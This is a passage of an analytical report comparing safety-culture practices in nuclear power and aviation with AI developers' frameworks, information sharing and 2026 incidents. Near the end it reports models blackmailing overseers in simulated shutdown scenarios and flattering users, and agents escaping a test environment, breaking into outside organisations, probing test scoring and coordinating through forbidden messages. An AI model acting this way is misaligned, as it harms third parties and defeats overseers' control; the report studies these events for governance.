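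On this evidence, a common code can change conduct without outside checks when members already benefit from following it, as was the case with accidents. Otherwise, someone independent has to see the results, and bad results have to have consequences for the member. When outsiders can see only who has joined, a careless company benefits as much from membership as a careful one.

The results need not be public, since INPO kept its grades secret. But public figures let people with no stake in the industry test its claims, and King and Lenox warn that in many industries a study like theirs would be almost impossible. Lenox suggests that governments publish more data on individual companies, so that the public can punish a polluter instead of its whole industry. That would make it harder for free riders to hide. It would also weaken the motive that united the nuclear utilities, because a company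 the public can tell apart from its rivals has less reason to care how those rivals behave.

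## How do aviation organisations share safety practice and keep their own cultures?

Unlike the utilities that founded INPO, airlines compete for the same passengers on the same routes, but they still tell one another about their mistakes. At one British airport, rival companies have adopted the same written procedures while keeping their own management and habits. Aviation researchers have also asked staff in dozens of organisations much the same questions about safety culture. Nobody appears to have done this for AI developers.

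### Reports that nobody can use against the reporter

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

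NASA's analysts remove identifying details before they share a report, and the FAA has agreed not to use these reports as evidence against the people who file them. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and tells NASA within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, so the scheme draws much the same line between error and misconduct that Reason wanted in a just culture.

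The FAA added its own non-punitive programmes in the late 1990s. Its *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives an example from 2017, when an airline crew reported that they had landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower. The pilots told investigators that they had seen only the taxiway lights, because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. If they had feared for their licences and kept quiet, the next crew might have made the same mistake. The FAA still takes legal action against reckless conduct, flagrant violations and companies that refuse to correct a problem.

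Airlines also pool their data. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which began in about 2008, combines voluntary reports with other information from government and industry. By 2018, 46 airlines were taking part, and the data came from operators that accounted for 99 per cent of American airlines' commercial operations. In some reports, pilots said they were getting false warnings that they were too close to the ground, and they were starting to disregard them. A single airline might have attributed the complaints to its own pilots or equipment. ASIAS analysts worked out what set off the unnecessary warnings, the industry adopted two measures to reduce them, and pilots then reported fewer.

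Companies share safety information only while they trust the rules that protect it. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October 2026 FAA order that protects certain information shared by industry groups. The order covers the new U.S. Aviation Safety Team, which has absorbed the body that decides how the industry should respond to the hazards it finds.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

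That body, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), was founded in 1997 and brings together airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies. According to its 2017 slides, CAST works through voluntary commitments, decisions by consensus and reliance on data. Its 2016 slides show how the work is divided. One team analyses accidents to find out what went wrong, and another designs measures, which CAST calls safety enhancements. A third group maintains the overall safety plan, checks whether the measures work and looks for new risks.

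Members of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) had adopted more than 100 safety enhancements by 2018. Adoption is voluntary, but FAA inspectors check that each airline has considered the risks CAST identified, and may inspect an airline more often if it has not. Airlines can therefore choose how to address each hazard, which leaves more room for company habits than a uniform rule would.

CAST's original goal was to cut the fatal accident rate of American commercial aviation by 80 per cent by 2007. The FAA reports that the "fatality risk" fell by 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008, a slightly different measure and period. It credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", and NHTSA (2016), the American road safety regulator, repeats both the figure and the qualification. There is no comparison group, since almost every American airline flew under the same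 arrangements. Fatal accidents are also so rare that a few can change the rate noticeably. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Warns of Rising Risk in Mixed-Use Airspace Near Busy Airports* (2026) reports 12 fatal airliner accidents worldwide in 2025. The fall in false ground warnings is better evidence that the method works, because one can trace it from pilots' reports to the remedy and then to pilots' later reports.

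One of those 12 accidents was the collision of an American Airlines regional jet with an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed all 67 people on the two aircraft. A US National Academies review published in November 2026 concluded that the FAA and the Army had done too little beforehand to identify and address recurring collision risks, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026). AVweb's *Senate Panel Advances FAA Safety Review* (2026) reports that the head of the American accident investigation board said many FAA staff had been afraid to talk to her investigators. "It's not a good culture right now," she told senators. Some of the FAA's own staff were evidently still afraid to speak, although the agency had spent more than 20 years persuading airline staff that they could do so without fear.

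### Fifteen organisations at one airport

The collision happened where two organisations' operations met, and a group of companies at London Luton Airport set out to manage risks of that kind. The idea came from surveys of air traffic control providers. Smeltink, Stroeve and Kirwan explain in *Advancing Safety in Organisations* that these providers kept mentioning risks that depended on airports, airlines or ground handlers (the companies that load, guide and service parked aircraft). Those organisations did not always know they were creating the risks.

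In late 2016 six organisations at Luton Airport each surveyed their staff about safety culture, with help from Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic. According to *The Luton Safety Stack* (Kirwan, Blanchard and Flaherty, 2017), they then met and told one another where they were doing well and where they needed support, without sharing their detailed results. In January 2017 they formed a group called the Safety Stack, led by the airport, which grew to 15 organisations, including airlines, air traffic control and competing ground handlers.

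Members meet about every three months to discuss recent incidents that involved more than one of them. They also agreed to warn competitors about events that could happen at those companies too. Kirwan and his co-authors say these warnings are courteous and also make business sense, because a failure at one company disrupts the whole airport.

Ground handling changed most. Handlers and airlines had prepared for an aircraft's arrival, wedged its wheels and placed cones around it in different ways. Kirwan, Reader and colleagues (2019) report in *Learning Curve* that members wrote 28 common procedures, each a single page with diagrams. Smeltink and colleagues describe a meeting where air traffic control asked one ground handler to change a procedure. The handler agreed, and two rival handlers immediately agreed to do the same. Previously, a handler that wanted another to change something would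 ask the airport to pass on the request.

Smeltink and colleagues attribute part of this to who attended. Members sent people who were close to daily operations and had enough influence to change them. Staff of smaller companies also spoke up, though they often kept quiet at other meetings because they felt their voice was "too small". People could also spend time with a controller, a de-icer or a pilot to see the pressures of another job. An airline's article in International Airport Review describes plans for "Safety Leaders", staff recognisable across the airport who could challenge anyone's unsafe behaviour.

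The Stack also uses a British aviation brand, "We are Safety", which its promoters hope will foster an identity built on safety. Staff who identify with it as well as with easyJet or air traffic control would have a dual identity, but nobody at Luton seems to have measured whether any do. The organisations have kept some differences. In 2019 they were still comparing how each one separates honest error from misconduct, and working towards a common approach. They had standardised their overlapping tasks before they tried to agree on how to treat their own employees.

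In the first year with the common procedures, ground-handling damage incidents fell by 100 per cent from the previous year, while traffic grew by 5 per cent and punctuality improved by 7 per cent. Kirwan and colleagues do not say how many incidents there were before, and a fall from three to none would mean much less than a fall from thirty. They had no similar airport for comparison, and their account comes from people who helped run the project. The result is encouraging because the procedures dealt directly with the work that causes such damage, but it is weak evidence that the members' safety cultures improved in general.

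Luton's members also had advantages that AI developers lack. They work on the same aircraft on the same day, so a rival's bad habit can damage their property within hours. The airport could also bring them all together.

### One questionnaire in many countries

The surveys that started the Luton project came from air traffic control. Eurocontrol developed them after two disasters, a runway collision at Milan in 2001 and a mid-air collision over the German town of Überlingen in 2002. Take-up was slow until 2010, when several chief executives told others at a workshop that they could trust the process. Staff answer about 55 questions on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The answers go straight to an outside body, usually a university, and neither Eurocontrol nor the employer sees the raw data. Researchers then discuss the results in workshops with staff, who can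 explain the reasons for low scores. The London School of Economics, which analyses many of the surveys, says in its account of their impact that more than 30 providers, with over 50,000 staff in total, have used them.

Comparing providers' safety cultures is harder than surveying them. *Development of a methodology for understanding and enhancing safety culture* (Mearns, Kirwan and colleagues, 2013) found the first version of the survey useful locally, but it only partly achieved the aim of measuring safety culture consistently across Europe. *Safety sans frontières* (Reader, Noort and colleagues, 2015) tested a later version in 17 countries. The survey received 10,717 replies, with an average response rate of 61 per cent, and the paper analysed those of about 6,400 operational staff and managers. Nineteen questions covered six topics, such as incident reporting and managers' commitment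 to safety. One statement read "People who raise safety issues are seen as troublemakers".

Their test of whether the questions meant the same thing everywhere treats each answer as the sum of three things:

answer = a + (b × opinion) + error

Here "opinion" is what a person really thinks about a topic, b is how strongly the question reflects that opinion, and a is the answer a person would give if their opinion were at zero on its scale. If a and b are the same in two groups, a gap between their average answers reflects a gap in opinion. If a differs, people with the same opinion give different answers depending on their group.

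Reader and colleagues compared operational staff and managers in four regions of Europe, eight groups in all. They measured how well the model fitted the data on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. In the model, b is how strongly the answer to a question is linked to the underlying attitude, and a is the baseline answer. Requiring b to be the same in every group lowered the index only from 0.918 to 0.899, but requiring a to be the same as well lowered it to 0.747, mostly because of the operational staff. Answers were therefore linked to attitudes about as strongly across Europe, but a controller in one region might tick "agree" where an equally satisfied controller in another would tick "neither". Reader and colleagues concluded that researchers can compare safety culture between countries, but their test supports this more for managers than for operational staff.

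The differences in average scores were nevertheless large, as two of the six topics show:

| Region | Managers' commitment: operational staff | Managers' commitment: managers | Incident reporting: operational staff | Incident reporting: managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Europe | 4.24 | 4.44 | 4.08 | 4.17 |
| Western Europe | 3.47 | 3.90 | 3.23 | 3.42 |
| Eastern Europe | 3.71 | 4.03 | 3.00 | 3.37 |
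| Southern Europe | 2.50 | 4.03 | 2.26 | 3.55 |

In southern Europe, managers thought reporting an incident was reasonably safe, but the staff who would have to report it did not. A survey of managers alone would have missed this difference.

National culture may explain part of the regional pattern. Reader and colleagues compared the scores with Hofstede's country ratings, including "uncertainty avoidance", or how uncomfortable people feel with new or ambiguous situations. Countries with higher uncertainty avoidance tended to have lower scores, and the correlation was strongest for incident reporting (−0.40). People who dislike uncertainty may be reluctant to admit a mistake when they can't tell what will follow. But the comparison covered only 17 countries, and differences in regulation or training could produce the same pattern.

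Noort, Reader and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between national culture and safety culture*, found the same link among 13,616 staff in 21 countries. They warned that a simple ranking would always make organisations in uncertainty-avoiding countries look worse, and proposed adjusting scores for uncertainty avoidance. The adjustment helps a provider find similar organisations to learn from, but it would be a mistake to use it to judge danger. If controllers keep quiet about near misses, the airspace is no safer because national culture is the reason.

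### Whether good scores mean fewer accidents

Reader and colleagues collected no accident data, so their study can't show whether providers with high scores are safer. *Patient Safety Culture in European Hospitals*, which combined questionnaires with interviews and observation, gives reason to doubt that they are, because it found that scores sometimes conflicted with what staff did.

Jennifer Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes had better records in 2014, because American nuclear plants all report the same performance measures. They compared safety culture survey scores from nearly every plant in the country with the plants' performance in the same year and the next. Plants with better scores tended to perform better in the same year on several measures. The link with the following year's performance was weaker and depended more on the measure. The same-year link can't show whether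 safety culture affected performance or performance affected the scores, so the weaker link is the relevant one for prediction.

Accidents can also change survey answers. In 2010 Jeremy Beus and colleagues combined earlier studies of workplace injuries and "safety climate", which is employees' view at a given time of how much their organisation cares about safety. Past injuries predicted safety climate better than safety climate predicted later injuries. People who have seen a colleague hurt reasonably conclude that the company is less safe than they thought. Of the topics the surveys covered, employees' belief that management was committed to safety best predicted injuries. Scores predicted injuries less well over longer periods, which suggests that survey results go out of date.

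These studies support using surveys to find problems, but give much less support to using them to predict disasters. Most of the injuries Beus and colleagues counted were to the workers themselves, whereas the accidents that most worried Reason are rare and harm outsiders. An AI developer with few workplace injuries could still release a dangerous model.

### What a survey of AI developers would need

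The AI Safety Index grades developers mainly on what they publish, and a survey could add what their staff see. Employees at every developer would need to answer the same questions. Some could come from air traffic control almost unchanged, such as whether there are enough staff to do the work safely. Others would have to be new, such as asking testers whether they could delay a launch without harming their careers, and engineers whether they had ever seen anyone bypass a safeguard to save time. Researchers would have to translate the questions into Chinese and French, have someone else translate them back to catch changes of meaning, and repeat Reader and colleagues' test before comparing companies. Staff who joined Anthropic because they worry about AI might mark their employer down for something that staff elsewhere would not notice, and so have a different a in the equation above.

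Researchers would also have to report results separately for research, product, safety and management, because averages can hide large differences, as the southern European scores show. This makes anonymity harder to protect, since a table of answers from a six-person safety team may identify its one unhappy member. The survey should therefore not report on very small groups. Reader and colleagues did not even ask for age or gender. Developers would also need to promise that taking part does not breach any confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement.

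Whoever holds the answers would have to be trusted by both staff and companies, and a university is the obvious candidate. The Future of Life Institute already sends developers a questionnaire, but it campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so companies have a reason to withhold their staff's answers. CHIRP, a British aviation charity, has strict rules for protecting the people who report to it. It passes on a concern only if the person who reported it agrees, and only after removing anything that could identify them, according to *Useful links*, a page by the CAA, the British aviation regulator.

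If developers refused to take part, researchers could survey their staff directly. Kirwan and colleagues describe a survey supported by the European pilots' association. It aimed for 2,000 replies and received 7,239, from pilots at 33 airlines. Pilots with insecure contracts tended to give lower scores. AI researchers have no comparable association, and a survey of volunteers would probably attract the most worried and the most loyal staff.

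The hardest decision is what to publish. Reader and colleagues kept the countries they studied anonymous because public pressure can lead an organisation to hide problems or coach staff to answer favourably. But secrecy would let a careless developer get credit for taking part, as careless chemical companies did. One compromise is to follow the Banking Standards Board, which published results for the whole industry and gave each company its own results privately.

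Researchers would then have to check the answers against recorded incidents, which requires developers to record the same things. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers report harms and near misses to government, independent experts and one another. Only developers that contribute reports would receive other developers' reports, to prevent free riding. But a raw count of incidents would make a company whose staff honestly report everything look less safe. A fairer measure might be the share of serious problems that a company's own staff found before outsiders did.

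The Index covers nine companies, which is also too few for a comparison of averages to prove much. With nine pairs of numbers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Researchers would have many more cases if they compared teams within companies. They would also need to repeat the survey every year, starting before the next serious incident. If they had started at OpenAI just after its agents broke into Hugging Face, low scores might have reflected only the staff's reaction to news of the break-in.

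## What common rules and practices have AI developers adopted?

Since 2023, AI developers have adopted many of the same written rules, though they have no common staff survey. Some rules spread because companies copied one another, and others came from an industry association or from governments. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models, which is the closest AI developers have come to the visits nuclear engineers make to other companies' plants.

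### One company's policy becomes a joint promise

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea behind frontier safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that September and said it hoped to start a "race to the top". OpenAI published a draft of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Companies could easily adopt the idea because each chose its own thresholds and judged its own models.

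A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. The UK government, which organised the summit with South Korea, said the signatories included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who led a scientific report on AI safety for the governments involved, welcomed the promise but said that regulation would have to back it up.

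The companies gave themselves until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the 16, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept the promise. Four more companies had signed by the end of the year. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, shows that 12 of the 20 had produced a framework by then. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on devices.

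The eight companies that fell short suffered no penalty. Free riding was easier here than in the chemical industry's Responsible Care scheme, whose members at least had to send in a signed form every year. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed up.

A company may also publish a framework without fully putting it into practice. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), which the institute used as evidence for an earlier edition of its AI Safety Index, compares how far each company had implemented its framework. Anthropic and xAI said they had put most of theirs into effect. OpenAI was still doing so, and the institute could not tell how far Google DeepMind or Meta had got. In the following summer's Index, the institute found that xAI had no one with defined authority to stop a release.

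### What the frameworks have in common

METR compared the 12 frameworks in December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies nine elements that recur in them.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | none |
| Some form of oversight | 12 | none |
| A plan for revising the framework | 12 | none |
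| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| A timetable for tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out everything a model can do | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

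The three elements in every framework are among the least burdensome for a company. Any developer can say that it has some safeguards, that someone oversees them and that it will update the document. The two least common elements could delay a product or end a project. Only six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi.

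Counting shared elements also makes the frameworks look more alike than they are. METR lists xAI among the companies that set conditions for halting a release. But the Future of Life Institute points to a passage in the same xAI framework stating that the "expected benefits of model deployment may outweigh the risks" shown by a benchmark. xAI could therefore follow its framework and still release a model that had failed a test.

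The count is also out of date in at least one respect, because METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained a pledge to pause that Anthropic has since withdrawn. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of that policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. Revision is reasonable when the technology changes so fast, but Anthropic could make these changes without asking any other signatory, and the others had no agreed way to object. Companies therefore hold one another only weakly to having a framework, and hardly at all to what is in it.

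### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, when the Forum said its members "share a desire to get it right on safety". These six were still the only members in 2026. The Forum's *Membership* sets entry conditions, including a proven commitment to safety and evidence that a company can build or deploy frontier models at scale.

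Selective entry can keep out free riders, which the chemical industry's association failed to do. It also leaves out xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer, so the Forum has no authority over several of the companies with the lowest grades in the AI Safety Index.

Six companies have frameworks that contain all nine of METR's elements, and five of them are Forum members. Amazon, the only other Forum member, lacks one element. The Forum published a brief on the components of a good framework in November 2024, before Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks, so the brief may have helped make the frameworks similar. But these large companies also have policy staff who could have read the earlier frameworks themselves.

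The Frontier Model Forum mostly writes guidance. The Forum's *Publications* lists 18 briefs and five technical reports up to September 2026, on subjects such as red-teaming and security for AI agents. None of them assesses a member the way INPO grades a nuclear plant.

In March 2025 all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information, after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out its limits. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information the agreement covers: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards); attempts to steal or tamper with models; and abilities shown by models that could do large-scale harm. A company that receives such information may use it only to improve safety or security.

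In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that the agreement was working. It said members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, better safety protocols and information about security flaws, and that it had used this material to write guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes. But the Forum gave no figures or examples, so outsiders cannot tell how much members shared.

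The agreement is also better suited to reporting outside attacks than a company's own mistakes. A company loses little by reporting that a criminal found a new jailbreak, since the same jailbreak probably works on its rivals' models. It loses more by reporting that its own staff skipped a test or gave an agent the wrong permissions. Reason's informed culture depends on people reporting their own errors, but none of the three categories explicitly includes such errors.

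In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum favoured voluntary sharing of near misses over compulsory reports to government. It warned that companies would hold back if telling one another something could create a legal duty to report it. NASA's reporting scheme for pilots rests on similar reasoning, but pilots report to an agency that does not compete with their airlines.

Competition law may also make developers cautious. In September 2026, two American senators proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* (Asianet Newsable, relaying a Bloomberg report). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company did not need an exemption for its safety talks with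 Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies also plan a separate standards authority, modelled on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves.

### Drafting a common threshold

Through the Frontier Model Forum, competing developers have partly agreed on when a model's potential to help with biological weapons calls for more precautions. For the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), staff compared the six members' thresholds and held discussions with the companies and outside experts. They found slight variations on the idea that a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards once it gives people with little scientific training significantly more help in making or using a biological weapon than they could get elsewhere. The members fully agreed only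 on the danger from such novices. Several also had thresholds for help to experts, but these differed.

The companies had not agreed how much extra help would cross the common threshold, and the Forum admitted that each company would have to use its own judgement. They also disagreed about what to compare the model with. OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, and Amazon and Meta used whatever else was publicly available.

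Whether a model crosses a developer's risk threshold can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose 1 in 100 untrained people could complete some dangerous step with the tools of 2021, 8 in 100 could do it with the tools available today, and 10 in 100 could do it with a new model. The model makes success ten times as likely as in 2021, but only a quarter more likely than today, which a company could decide was not significant. Once released, the model would become part of the baseline for the next company's model. A series of such releases could make success much more likely without any developer crossing its threshold.

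The Forum recognised this problem but also thought that a fixed year might be too rigid in the long run, and left the question open. One argument for the moving baseline is that holding back one model protects few people if users can get the same help elsewhere.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since rewritten their thresholds, but both companies' versions still refer to help for people with modest skills or resources. This suggests a real but loose norm.

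In autumn 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a common scale for rating jailbreaks that could help people carry out cyberattacks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score how much dangerous capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and invited comments until 21 December. If the ratings agree, security engineers at Google and Amazon will mean the same thing when they call a jailbreak serious.

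Engineers could use this scale every week to decide which weakness to repair first, so it has a better chance of becoming a shared practice than a threshold that a company consults a few times a year. However, it sets no deadlines for repairs. Senior staff from five member companies, all except Meta, praised the scale in the announcement. Anthropic's spokeswoman thanked the security experts across the member companies who wrote it. If a common identity is forming anywhere in the industry, it is probably among specialists like these, who share a problem and already use the same technical terms.

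### Testing a rival's model

OpenAI and Anthropic went further than either the Seoul promise or the Forum required. In June and July 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so they would not interfere with the tests.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models in simulated situations, such as a user asking for help with a crime or the model learning that someone was about to shut it down. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic's models to help with dangerous requests. All the models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail the person in charge when the simulation gave them a strong reason and a clear chance. All except OpenAI's o3 flattered users to some degree.

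OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found them good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but easier to jailbreak than its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to expose invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time and so made few mistakes. OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more often and made more mistakes.

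Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the right balance on uncertain questions was probably in the middle, with OpenAI's models refusing more often and Anthropic's less. Both companies warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. Anthropic, for instance, had developed its tests on its own models and knew them far better than OpenAI's.

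Anthropic and OpenAI remained rivals throughout. A few weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing the company of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. The staff involved could be competitors in one role and fellow testers in another, like the engineers with a dual identity in the imagined incident review.

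Testing each other's models is not yet a shared practice at OpenAI and Anthropic, which appear to have published only one round and then spent more than a year in talks. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they were close to a formal agreement. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reported that the proposed agreement would be legally binding and give each company access to the other's commercial models through the ordinary software interface. Neither would keep data from the tests. The companies were still negotiating when Rai wrote.

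The proposed terms cover models already on sale, so a tester would find a fault only after customers had the model. The tests also would not cover the company itself. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that risk also depends on how a developer uses models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety. They want auditors to see governance records, interview staff and review safety culture periodically. They also want auditors to be free of commercial influence, which a direct competitor cannot be.

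However, a competitor has a reason to look hard for faults, whereas an auditor who depends on the company's fees may be lenient in order to be hired again. INPO's visiting engineers came from utilities that did not compete with the plant they inspected, but AI developers do compete, and they might be more willing to let one another test a finished model than inspect their internal operations.

### Europe's measure on risk culture

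The European Union has written safety culture into its rules for AI. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter requires them to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, base release decisions on whether the risks are acceptable, and keep records for at least ten years.

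Under Measure 8.3 of that chapter, companies promise to promote "a healthy risk culture", so that the people responsible for systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The code lists indicators of such a culture:

- Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- People who assess risks have enough independence, and their incentives do not reward excessive risk-taking.
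- Anonymous surveys find that staff feel able to raise concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports.
- The company reminds staff of its whistleblowing policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against staff who take information about systemic risks to the authorities.

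Like INSAG's questions for nuclear plants, these indicators turn an attitude into observable signs. They cover Reason's reporting culture well but learning less well, and none of them concerns other companies' accidents, which INPO's members must study. The survey indicator comes closer than any other rule for AI to the questionnaires used in European air traffic control, but each company would run its own survey, so the answers would not be comparable. The indicators are also only examples.

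Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to Controlplane Labs' *they asked for regulation*, a blog post that criticises how little AI companies disclose. Mistral signed too, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the EU AI Act. The leading Chinese developers did not sign either.

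Not every signatory's framework describes the culture the company promised. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' frameworks with Measure 8.3. Anthropic's and OpenAI's gave staff ways to raise concerns, and OpenAI's also let them see summaries of test results and of the safety advisers' recommendations. Google DeepMind's mentioned neither internal reporting nor protection from retaliation, although Google had signed. Companies may put such protections in other documents, and Google has disclosed some of its whistleblowing policy elsewhere.

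The European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It could establish whether a company had retaliated against a whistleblower or failed to circulate its whistleblowing policy, but it would find it much harder to prove that staff were afraid to challenge a launch. The American nuclear regulator faced a similar difficulty and never made a good safety culture a legal requirement. Measure 8.3 goes somewhat further, because signatories rely on the code to show that they obey the law. It may therefore change practices inside each company, but it does little to align practices across companies, since each one answers to the Commission separately.

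Membership of these schemes also varies. Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the Seoul promise but refused to sign the European code. xAI is outside the Forum but signed the code's safety chapter. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have joined all three, so any common identity built on these schemes would start with five American companies.

### Laws that turn promises into duties

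California has made part of the Seoul promise compulsory. Since 1 January 2026, its law SB 53 has required large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. The law also covers incident reports and protects whistleblowers. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. Anthropic was the first major company to publish its plan for complying with the Californian law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic had supported the law and praised it for letting developers decide how to implement their safety measures.

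California's important addition is the obligation to comply. A company that ignored its Seoul promise risked only criticism, but a large developer that breaks its own framework in California risks a fine. The company still writes the framework, though, and each promise it adds is another it can be fined for breaking, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less. Anthropic now publishes a separate framework for the Californian law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which lets it state its ambitions in the policy and its legal commitments in the framework.

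Industry practice has also influenced which laws pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest proposals had failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. A policy that Anthropic wrote for itself in 2023 therefore helped to shape what California now requires of its rivals. Companies already knew how to follow the resulting law, but it has the same main gap as their own policies, because a developer can comply fully while setting thresholds that no other developer would accept.

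## Have the AI incidents of 2026 made developers answer for one another?

Nuclear utilities took responsibility for one another's plants only after part of a reactor core melted. AI developers had a serious accident of their own in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets shared by researchers and businesses.

### What the companies disclosed

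OpenAI had reduced its models' usual refusals to measure how well they could hack. The agents got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) said at first that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's request. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. It also found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation.

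Other developers then admitted breaches during their own tests. Anadolu Agency covered Anthropic's first admission in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and Reuters mentioned a later one in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Google has acknowledged breaches too.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Whom it told | What it disclosed |
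|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The public | It had stopped an intrusion by an autonomous AI system |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The public | The agents were its own |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The public, and the owners of the services | The agents had used accounts on four other services, and models in other tests had used a few more |
| 30 July | Anthropic | The public | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April |
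| 5 August | OpenAI | Security specialists at the Black Hat conference | The agents had worked together through messages they were not supposed to exchange |
| By 26 August | Meta | The public | Its models had also broken into real systems during tests |
| 26 August | OpenAI | The public | Missed warnings, and a break-in to its own internal systems |
| Early September | Anthropic | The public | A fourth incident |

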